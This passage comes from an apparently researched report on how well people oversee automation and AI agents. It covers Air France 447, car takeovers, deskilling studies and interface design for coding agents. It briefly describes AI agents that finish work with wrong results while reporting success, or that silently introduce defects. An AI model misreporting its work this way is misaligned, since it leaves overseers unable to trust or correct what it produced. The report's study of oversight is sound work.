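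The last objection started a longer argument. The valve had failed while the procedure system kept working. Wickens and colleagues say a proper test requires the aid itself to break down or give wrong advice. A working aid that helps people manage faults might well improve their response to a fault.

Skraaning and Jamieson replied in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that this definition is too narrow. They describe aviation accidents and incidents in which the automation worked as designed but acted on bad data from another part of the aircraft. On the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, a faulty sensor led working software to push the nose down. It makes little difference to a pilot which component is to blame. They also reject counting every misunderstanding as an automation failure, because a prediction about so many different events would be almost impossible to test.

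Other researchers want to ask different questions. Mumaw, in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), argues that the field should focus on what the interface shows the crew about the automation, whether or not anything has broken. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, proposes studying how a whole system of people and machines responds to failures.

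Cooke describes an experiment in which teams controlling a simulated drone had to photograph targets. In some cases, part of a display stopped showing location information, and the people on the team made up for it by sharing what they knew. In others, a teammate they believed to be an AI, actually a person following instructions, misunderstood what they wanted. The teams then repeated the request until it worked or moved on without the photograph. Some participants assumed that the mistake must be their own because the AI should know the task better than they did, and a person who thinks this way may not take over when the AI fails.

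The definition matters because people need different abilities to handle visible and hidden failures. In the nuclear study, the procedure system could not continue past the stuck valve, so the crew knew that something needed their attention. This is close to Bainbridge's recommendation that automatic systems should fail obviously. In the robotic arm experiment, the autopilot kept following the wrong line as if nothing were wrong. An AI agent can fail in either way. It may stop and report that it cannot log in to a database, or it may finish the job with the wrong dates and report success. The nuclear results give some reason for optimism about how trained people handle visible failures, but almost none about hidden ones.

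Overall, the laboratory experiments make it likely that people, at least those new to a task, cope worse with failures when a machine has been choosing their actions for them. The experiments do not support the broader claim that every increase in automation has this effect. The nuclear study is evidence against that claim, but it was too small, and its failures too easy to notice, to show that experts are unaffected. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) later described further simulator studies of failures in which automatic systems work against each other or act outside their limits.

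Better displays may help people handle automation failures without reducing the automation. Wickens reports an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the software recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought two aircraft too close together. People handled this first failure much better if they also had a side view of the aircraft's altitudes, which showed the new conflict. The side view also improved their situation awareness. This supports redesigning the overseer's work, though the experiment didn't test the display with a less automated aid.

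### How long the person has

A person can successfully take over from an automated system only if they notice the problem, work out what is happening and act before the damage becomes irreversible. Suppose an operator needs 5 seconds to notice a fault, 60 to understand it and 10 to act. They have time to handle a fault that would cause irreversible damage after five minutes, but not one that would do so after 30 seconds, unless they can respond effectively without first understanding the cause.

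When a failure leaves operators time to react but not to think, Bainbridge recommended that they "buy time" with actions they have practised until they no longer need to think about them. Operators have to practise these actions often, and designers have to understand the possible failures well enough to be sure that the drills cover every type. If a failure demands more actions than a person can complete in time, the machine has to do some of them.

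She noted that even perfect situation awareness is useless for the fastest failures, because earlier readings give no warning of them. It is valuable for slower failures, but it takes time to build. It includes the operators' predictions and their decisions about what to do next, as well as the readings, which is why operators taking over a manually controlled plant came in early.

A user can often pause an AI agent and spend an hour reading what it did, whereas a pilot cannot stop an aircraft in the air. For much office work, the hard part of taking over is therefore understanding the situation rather than reacting quickly. The exception is a single command that does irreversible damage in less than a second, so safeguards have to act before it runs.

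### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, and two copilots were at the controls. The French investigators give the sequence second by second in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012):

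| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | The airspeed readings disagree and the autopilot disconnects. The copilot who is flying takes over and pulls the nose up. |
| 0:11 | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. |
| 0:46 | A stall warning begins to sound and continues for 54 seconds. The copilot who is flying still holds the nose up. |
| 1:37 | The captain returns. The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and within seconds the warning stops. |
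| 4:23 | The aircraft hits the sea. |

When the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was in level flight at 35,000 feet and its engines were working. The airspeed readings were wrong for about a minute at most. Keeping the nose and engine power roughly where they were, the kind of drilled response Bainbridge had in mind, would have given the pilots plenty of time to work out the problem. Instead, their first actions used up that time in less than a minute. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up.

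The crew then received contradictory information. The software discarded its measurements of the wings' angle to the oncoming air when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the stall warning went silent while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. No cockpit instrument displayed the angle directly, and the crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled.

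The captain had more experience than either copilot, but he was in a worse position in one respect, because he had missed the minute and a half of events that would have explained the displays. He had less than three minutes to reconstruct what had happened, while Bainbridge's manual operators had at least fifteen minutes and a process that was running normally.

Training might have helped more than an earlier return. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude, or handling unreliable airspeed there. The magazine summary in Flying's *The Final Chapter* says that almost all the events leading to the crash had to do with crew training and expectations. (Whether pilots lose flying skills over the years is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

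The accident also shows a limit to Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously. An alarm and a message made the autopilot's disconnection obvious, but the crew learned from them only that they now had control. They still had to work out why the autopilot had disconnected and what they needed to do.

The BEA examined earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude, and those crews kept control, so it would be wrong to conclude from this accident that pilots usually fail in this situation. The accident is good evidence of how a takeover can go wrong in a highly automated aircraft, but not of how often that happens or whether the same crew would have done better with less automation.

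### Taking over a car

Drivers have less training than pilots and often much less time to react. In cars with partial automation, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. With conditional automation, the next level up, drivers may do something else but must take over when the car signals them to.

Drivers do not watch the road as well as partial automation requires. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. About half of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators. With the system switched on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone, but their mental workload did not change measurably. The workload result gives little support to the idea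 that drivers look away because supervising leaves them with spare capacity.

Looking away from the road matters because a driver has little time to take over, and looking back uses some of it. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers took a little under three seconds on average to respond when they needed to take over. At 110 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 90 metres in three seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and faster if the situation was urgent or they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. An average from experiments may therefore underestimate how long a driver takes to respond when the car hands back control for the first time in a year.

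Drivers also take time to regain full control after they put their hands back on the wheel. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, *Transition to manual* (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation handed over, long enough to travel more than a kilometre at motorway speed. The short response times measure how soon people act, but are weak evidence of how well they understand the traffic around them when they do.

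In 2013, Google's self-driving car project, now Waymo, let employees use cars that drove themselves on motorways, on condition that they stayed ready to take over. Cameras in the cars recorded people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that people found it hard to take over because they had lost awareness of their surroundings. The project gave up on features that relied on the driver in an emergency and worked instead on cars that needed no driver.

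This removes the takeover, but the car must then reach a safe stop by itself when the software meets a situation it cannot handle, which is easier on a city street than in the fast lane of a motorway. Other manufacturers kept the driver and added a fallback. Under a United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, a car that asks its driver to take over must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds, and must bring itself to a stop if the driver does not respond. Most people can grab the wheel within ten seconds, but the drivers in Merat's study needed about four times as long to steer steadily again.

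## Do people lose the skills that oversight needs?

Discussions of deskilling often fail to separate three claims: that practised people get worse once a machine does their work, that newcomers who start with the machine never become good, and that people think less hard while they use AI. The copilots of Air France 447 had never practised flying by hand at high altitude, so they can't have lost that skill through disuse. A programmer who accepts an agent's work without much thought today may still be able to examine it tomorrow. Reduced effort is therefore different from a loss of ability, although people who make little effort for years will probably learn less.

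### Why unused skills fade

Automation stops operators from learning about a plant by running it, and Bainbridge argued that it also lets their existing knowledge fade. People retrieve knowledge from long-term memory efficiently only if they use it often. Experienced manual operators can use their many expectations about how a plant might behave to devise a response to an unfamiliar fault. Operators who follow a computer's advice get no practice at this. They can't count on a supervisor for help, because the supervisor may be just as out of practice.

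If this is right, people should lose only the abilities they stop using, and AI leaves some kinds of practice in place. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), developers said that with AI they read documentation and stepped through code line by line less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported practically no change in finding and fixing bugs. These impressions suggest that AI takes away some of the slow inspection that builds understanding, but not all contact with errors.

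### Practised pilots

The best study of pilots is from 2014. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with parts of the automation taken away. They averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. All had trained to fly without an autopilot or a flight director (a display that shows how to move the controls), but only two still practised this even sometimes.

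The pilots could still handle the aircraft. When they descended towards the airport without either aid, they went off course in one of 48 assignments. They missed five of 48 assigned altitudes, compared with one of 48 on autopilot, but that difference could be chance.

They had much more trouble keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues asked them to navigate without the flight computer, using radio beacons, a skill none of them practised any more. Almost all could tune a beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. Yet only one of the 16 finished the exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude. The more serious errors came from failing to check the chart and work out what had to happen next.

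The researchers also switched off the automatic warnings and introduced three instrument faults. One blocked the airspeed sensors, much as ice probably did on Air France 447. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. Eight of them set it off between four and thirteen times. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. When one altimeter was faulty, all the pilots again noticed a problem, but five never looked at the working altimeter on the other side of the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude.

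The results match a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, in which pilots were trained and then went four months without flying. They could still handle the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations got significantly worse. Bainbridge may therefore have worried too much about physical skill, at least in people who once learned it thoroughly. However, people who oversee AI agents rely almost entirely on mental skills, which fade faster.

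Casner and colleagues had not tested these pilots earlier in their careers, and had no comparison group of pilots who flew without automation. So the study shows that the pilots' navigation was weak, but not how much skill they had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the sessions made more navigation errors. The researchers think pilots lose the skill when they stop following what the automation is doing, but inattentive pilots may have been worse navigators all along. The simulated flights were also harder than real ones in one respect, because the copilot would not point out mistakes.

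### Practised doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system and used it only on some days. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

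The centres were also much busier in the second period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 of the study's examinations after introducing AI, compared with 795 before. Hurried doctors may look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

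Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The AI may have only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' own performance, or something else, such as the mix of patients, may have lowered detection whether the AI was on or off.

Three months is also a short time for doctors with an average of almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they worked without AI. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less over the screen when the AI was on. If that explains the result, the doctors may have picked up a habit they could drop, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost skill, though the missed adenomas would be just as bad for patients.

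A Norwegian trial tested whether the decline lasts. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres, so only the changes along each row of this table are comparable:

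| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian trial, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian trial, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was significantly worse after the AI was removed, though the trial could have missed a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors. They also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, perhaps because they paid it little attention. If so, using it was unlikely to weaken their skills. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline was real but temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days.

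That explanation does not fit a Japanese study with a similar mixture of work with and without AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from three years at one centre, where half the examination rooms had the software. Detection in the rooms without it did not decline. Doctors may have improved with experience, which could hide some loss of skill, but a drop as large as the Polish one would be hard to hide for three years.

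Budzyń and colleagues have since described their study as hypothesis-generating. The colonoscopy evidence as a whole leans against a lasting loss of skill in experienced doctors. But the doctors in these studies still moved the camera, looked at the screen and decided what to remove. An AI agent can take over a whole task, and no comparable study has followed experts who handed over whole tasks.

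### Thinking less hard

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who gave 936 examples of using AI in their jobs. The workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking. The thinking they still did shifted towards verifying information, fitting the AI's answers into their work and guiding the task. Overseers also verify and guide, so some of these workers may have been getting more practice at oversight. The survey relied on the workers' memory of their own effort and did not test whether their abilities changed.

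The other study, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), recorded the electrical brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain networks and remembered their own essays poorly. Mitchell and colleagues cite this as initial evidence that AI's negative effects on cognition may be measurable. In a commentary on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise its small sample, its analysis of the recordings and its inconsistent reporting of results.

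We would expect people to think less about an essay that ChatGPT is largely writing, so weaker brain connectivity during this easier task would not by itself be a sign of harm. The study also reported that some effects lingered when ChatGPT users later wrote without help. Lingering effects would be more worrying, but this finding needs a larger and more transparent study before anyone relies on it.

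### Newcomers

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign who gets to use AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. All used Python, but none had used Trio. Half could ask a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's main ideas.

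The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though the paper reports it as 17%. The average member of the AI group did about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. The AI group also saved little time, and the small difference in speed could have been due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the AI group had made fewer errors to learn from. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one in the AI group. Some of these errors, such as forgetting to wait for an operation to finish, forced people to understand how Trio works.

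This is good evidence that AI can slow learning, but the experiment lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards. Participants did not need to know Trio for their jobs, and the researchers told them to finish as fast as they could. They were new to Trio, but more than half had at least seven years of programming experience. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because the user does even less, but they did not test this. Tamkin works for Anthropic, which would presumably have preferred the opposite result.

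Other trials have had conflicting results on whether AI helps or harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took supervised tests. Access to an AI assistant raised their scores on later tests taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 61st percentile, and most of the gain remained a week later. The same paper describes a set of trials with 1,222 participants in which AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, which would move an average person to about the 34th percentile. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which students who had used ChatGPT did better on a practical test taken without it.

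The inexperienced doctors in Norway also did no worse after they lost access to the AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better without it than conventionally trained doctors did, but the comparison included only six doctors.

### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

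Part of the disagreement may come from how people use the AI. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted most participants by what they asked for:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
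| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who tried to understand the code did about as well as the group without AI, or better. Typing out the AI's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference. The two people who did best had let the AI write the code, which suggests that people can hand over the work and still learn from it, though this is based on only two people.

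The larger trials found a similar pattern. In Contractor and Reyes's study, the gains were mostly among people who asked for explanations, and people who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. In the trials with 1,222 participants, the harm was greatest among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

None of this proves that asking for explanations causes people to learn. As *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* points out, these experiments assigned access to AI at random but let participants choose how to use it. More curious or capable people may ask better questions and would have scored higher anyway. A better test would randomly assign some people to an assistant that explains and others to one that just supplies answers.

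### Who replaces the first overseers

Most people who review AI-written code today learned to program before an AI could do it for them. Automated plants in 1983 likewise relied on former manual operators. Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's warning about the next generation of operators to AI agents, arguing that users may never acquire the basic skills needed to become experts in the tasks they hand over.

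Even if experienced people keep their skills for life, their successors may not acquire them. Studies of experienced people can't show whether this will happen. The 747 pilots had all learned to fly without the automation, and Casner and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold if airlines reduce that training. The Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

An organisation might be slow to notice its workforce losing these skills. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers who learned the work by hand catch 60% of an AI's errors and those who did not catch 30%. Suppose also that each year 5% of the staff leave and reviewers who never did the work by hand replace them. After one year, the average falls from 60% to 58.5%, a change that few companies could detect. After ten years, it is 48%. By then, 40% of the reviewers have never done the work by hand, and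 fewer people are left to teach them.

There is little direct evidence yet on whether people are losing the skills that oversight needs. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, found that newer competitors practise differently from established ones, in a way consistent with practising alongside AI. The study does not establish that AI caused the difference.

### The objection that people adapt

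People have long lost skills to tools, often without missing them, as with long division. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When AI reliably points out polyps, doctors may spend less effort scanning each image and more on making sure the camera has covered the whole bowel wall, or on deciding which growths matter. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading.

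Whether a lost skill matters to oversight depends on whether a takeover, or the checking that leads to one, would call on it. That divides the skills in these studies roughly as follows:

| Work | What people could probably let go | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Fast routine use of radio beacons | Knowing where the aircraft is; comparing instruments when one looks wrong |
| Colonoscopy | Some of the scanning for polyps that AI reliably marks | Seeing the whole bowel wall; recognising growths that AI tends to miss |
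| Programming | Remembering exact syntax | Reading code; finding out why it fails; judging whether the design makes sense |

The objection holds for the middle column. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz partly because an AI or a web search can easily correct syntax errors. A hospital can also postpone an examination when its software breaks down, so its doctors may not need to match the software's detection rate at short notice.

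But the most worrying results concern the right-hand column. The pilots could still use the beacons but lost track of the flight, and some did not compare their instruments. The programmers who had AI fell furthest behind at finding errors. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that doctors will come to look for the software's marks instead of polyps, and so overlook what the software misses. This could happen even when the software is running normally.

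People may also be unable to keep the useful skills while dropping the others. Someone who would have learned to find errors in code by making and fixing their own might not learn to if an AI writes all the code from the start. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025), an economic model of education, describes a possible future in which basic literacy and advanced expertise in a skill keep their value while AI replaces the level in between. If most people become experts by working for years at the middle level, employers will need another way to train experts. They could pay people to do work that an AI could do more cheaply, or teach the same judgement through exercises, but nobody has shown that exercises would be enough.

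Adaptation is therefore most convincing where someone has worked out which skills people would need in a failure and regularly tests for them. Airlines can do some of this because they know many of the ways an aircraft can fail. It is harder for a company that uses one AI agent for contracts, code and accounts, because the agent's failures are more varied and less predictable.

### What nobody has measured

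These studies tested people on the old task without the machine, so they provide only indirect evidence about oversight. A pilot who navigates poorly by radio beacon might still notice that the flight computer is steering toward the wrong place. A doctor who finds as many adenomas as ever without AI might still trust the AI too much when it marks nothing.

The studies also cover short periods. Three months in Poland and an hour with Trio are weak evidence about what happens over a career. *PAUSE* mentions an analysis covering ten years and 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software. After ChatGPT appeared, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem it could solve, and later did worse on supervised tests of what they had retained. This is a rare sign of a lasting loss, but it concerns students' knowledge rather than their ability to check an AI's work.

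A direct test would randomly assign workers to use AI for all, some or none of a task over several years, and would regularly plant errors in AI-produced work for them to find. Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of errors caught would require only roughly 390 planted errors per group, or about 20 for each of 20 people. The real number would be higher because people differ in ability.

Keeping the groups apart would be harder. In Shen and Tamkin's first trial run, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. The session lasted little more than an hour. In a study lasting several years, an employer would have to enforce the ban while competitors used AI freely, and developers would replace the AI system being studied many times before the results came in.

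## Do current language model interfaces leave users unprepared?

A person can keep all their skills and still be unable to step in if the screen doesn't show them what the AI has done. Sendfull's *Isn't it Ironic?*, a 2025 newsletter about product design, suggests that current language model interfaces leave people "underprepared to intervene when needed". The newsletter takes much of its case from Simkute and colleagues, who compared studies of AI users with decades of research on industrial plants and cockpits, so the two sources make essentially one argument. Most of the evidence on AI in that argument comes from the early years of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, and language model products have changed a good deal since.

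### Four kinds of interface

| Interface | What the user sees | What stays hidden | When the user has to act | What they need to know then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | A finished answer | What the answer rests on and what it leaves out | After every reply | Enough about the subject to notice an error or a gap |
| Suggestions in an editor | A few proposed lines beside their own work | Which parts of the file led to the suggestion | Whenever a suggestion appears | What they were about to write, and whether the new lines do it |
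| Coding agent | A plan, a log, the changed files and a summary | Most small choices, unless the user reads the log and the code | When the agent asks a question, keeps running into blocks or finishes | What the agent has changed and what it assumed |
| Agent in a browser or in the background | Often just a question or the finished result | The pages it read, the forms it filled in and any work it passed to other agents | At an unpredictable moment, perhaps hours later | Which accounts and files it has touched, and what nobody can undo |

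In Claude's web and desktop apps, users can now connect the model to tools such as a calendar. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, they can set each action to run freely, require approval or never run. For example, a user might let Claude read the calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation. Automated checks are now the default in most Claude apps, so a user who first used the app to ask questions may not realise that it can act without their approval.

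Suggestions in an editor keep the user closest to the work because they are short and appear next to what the user has just written. In a survey that Simkute and colleagues cite, the main complaint about programming assistants was that users couldn't tell which part of their code or comments a suggestion came from. But a user who sees that a suggestion is wrong can reject it in a second or two.

Coding agents do more, so more of their work is hidden from the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Each user message set off about ten actions on average, and Claude wrote about 2,400 words before the user's next turn. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. So when the agent finishes, the user knows the aim but hasn't made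 most of the choices that determine whether the work is right. Approving a plan in advance doesn't solve this, because the agent makes many of those choices later. Agents also pass parts of a job to other agents working in parallel, and Anthropic accepts that users can then no longer follow the work as a single thread.

Agents that use other applications can return to the user in the middle of a job. Anthropic gives the example of an agent submitting receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. The agent doesn't know the limit, so it asks whether to look up the expense policy. The user can answer that easily, but to judge whether the earlier receipts are right, they would need to know how the agent read each photo and chose each category. The agent's question doesn't include that information.

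Some companies leave agents alone for longer. According to Anthropic, the self-driving technology company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished code changes in the morning. Like the captain of Air France 447, those reviewers missed the events that would explain what they see, but they have far more time to catch up.

### Which of the old problems remain

Simkute and colleagues describe four problems that AI users share with operators of older automated systems. Some have become more serious with agents, while others have eased.

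Language model interfaces shift users from producing work to evaluating it. Traders on a digital stock exchange went through a similar change earlier, when they moved from making trades to monitoring them. The trades came too fast to follow, so the traders watched at a more general level and missed some. Programmers faced with many Copilot suggestions similarly scanned them for familiar keywords. In a study by Vaithilingam and colleagues, people using Copilot failed to complete their tasks more often than people using ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they succeeded.

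Agents have made this shift larger. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed developers over time, and participants described going from doing the work to supervising it. The survey figures showed a change in the balance between creating and checking, but no increase in reviewing. That could mean that developers write less by hand. But if they also ship more code, they give each line less attention.

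Checking can be demanding even when AI helps with it. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI assistance with reading code increased developers' workload, regardless of code size or experience. Its explanation is that developers still have to understand the code, and must also manage the AI and compare its answers with their own understanding. One interviewee in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) felt obliged to read results "line by line" because they were accountable for them. CHI 2026 map's *When Help Hurts*, a review of a conference paper by Fan, Liu and colleagues, credits the researchers with isolating the effects of the interface and linking the burden of checking to stress and fatigue. The interface's effects matter because a company can redesign an interface without waiting for a better model.

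Automation also disrupts the way people work. When paper mills moved their operators into control rooms, the operators lost the smells and sounds that had helped them diagnose faults. Programmers who ask an assistant instead of searching a forum miss the competing answers and the arguments about them. AI adds tasks, such as writing prompts and adapting the output, and can change the order of the work. Long suggestions led some programmers to start writing code before they had decided on an overall design.

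Agents have eased part of this problem, since they can look through a user's files and need less explanation. They also encourage people to plan first, which returns programmers to their usual order of work but may not suit someone who works out what they want by trying things.

Interruptions have changed more. Early coding assistants showed suggestions while people were thinking. One programmer with five years' experience of Haskell knew what to write, but stopped to see whether Copilot had a better suggestion. Coding agents don't suggest completions as the user types, and automated checks have removed many of the permission prompts. The remaining interruptions are probably harder to deal with, because the user may have to leave other work and remember a task they last thought about an hour ago.

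The last problem is that automation makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. Autopilots reduced pilots' workload in straight flight, when it was already low. During landing, pilots had to reprogram the system while handling the landing procedures and the radio. Similarly, Copilot was good at short, repetitive code and poor at larger problems, where it could introduce errors that were hard to find.

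The claim that AI helps little with hard tasks is outdated because AI has improved. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), later published at the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues had 20 students solve problems with GitHub Copilot and with a coding agent called OpenHands. All the students used Copilot regularly, but none had used an agent before. They got 25% of the tasks right with Copilot and 60% with the agent. Those who succeeded spent about 25 minutes of their own time with Copilot and 12.5 with the agent. The students solved the two data analysis problems only with the agent.

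The students also reported less mental effort with the agent, but 55% said they understood Copilot's output better. The difference in understanding just missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file. Another found errors in Copilot's code useful because fixing them showed what had changed. Three of the four researchers were affiliated with All Hands AI, which makes OpenHands, so they had no obvious reason to look for this drawback in the agent.

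The results resemble the first half of the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves routine work. Chen and colleagues did not test the second half, in which people with more automation do worse when it fails, because they never made the agent fail and measured how well people took over. The older claim that AI makes hard tasks harder now applies mainly to evaluating the work. People can finish hard tasks with AI, including some they might not have managed alone, but they may understand less of the work when they have to judge whether it is right.

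### Silent defects in finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment that tested that decision directly. Each of the 36 participants had at least basic knowledge of Python and received six short programming tasks. A coding agent wrote the code straight into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before submitting each task, they had to pass built-in checks, which the instructions warned covered only basic functions.

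In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it contained a fault that made the checks fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. The remaining two had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. In one of these, the code had to combine a customer's charges, refunds and cancellations into a total, but it ignored refunds. The example supplied with the task still worked, but someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total wasn't zero.

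One participant didn't do their last silent-defect task, which left 71. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each task:

| How far participants got | Tasks | What happened to those that went no further |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the compulsory checks | 71 | 6 had no other check |
| Made some extra check | 65 | 23 had only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example |
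| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | In 5, it was the wrong risk |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 | In 5, the participant misread the evidence |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | In 4, the participant did not manage to fix it |
| Fixed the defect | 26 | |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check, which makes 28.

People made an extra check of the code in 92% of the tasks, but in 29 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they never checked anything specific to the task. Those whose checks produced evidence of the defect usually went on to fix it. The main difficulty was therefore knowing what to test, which a reminder to check the work carefully would not have told them.

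Participants also had little idea when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, and they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked better distinguished fixes from misses. The 16 participants who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost a full point more thorough on the one they fixed.

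The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably distinguished the tasks in which people found the defect. Time spent did distinguish them. People took 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 when they missed it, though part of that difference must be the time needed to make the fix. These results offer little help to an employer hoping to detect inattentive overseers with sensors.

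Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If these results hold in larger studies, experience using agents can't replace skill at the task itself.

Feedback may have helped too. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed in a fuller test. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They made extra checks about as often as before, but the checks were better targeted. Some of the gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. People at work rarely get this kind of feedback, because a silent defect may not surface for months, if at all.

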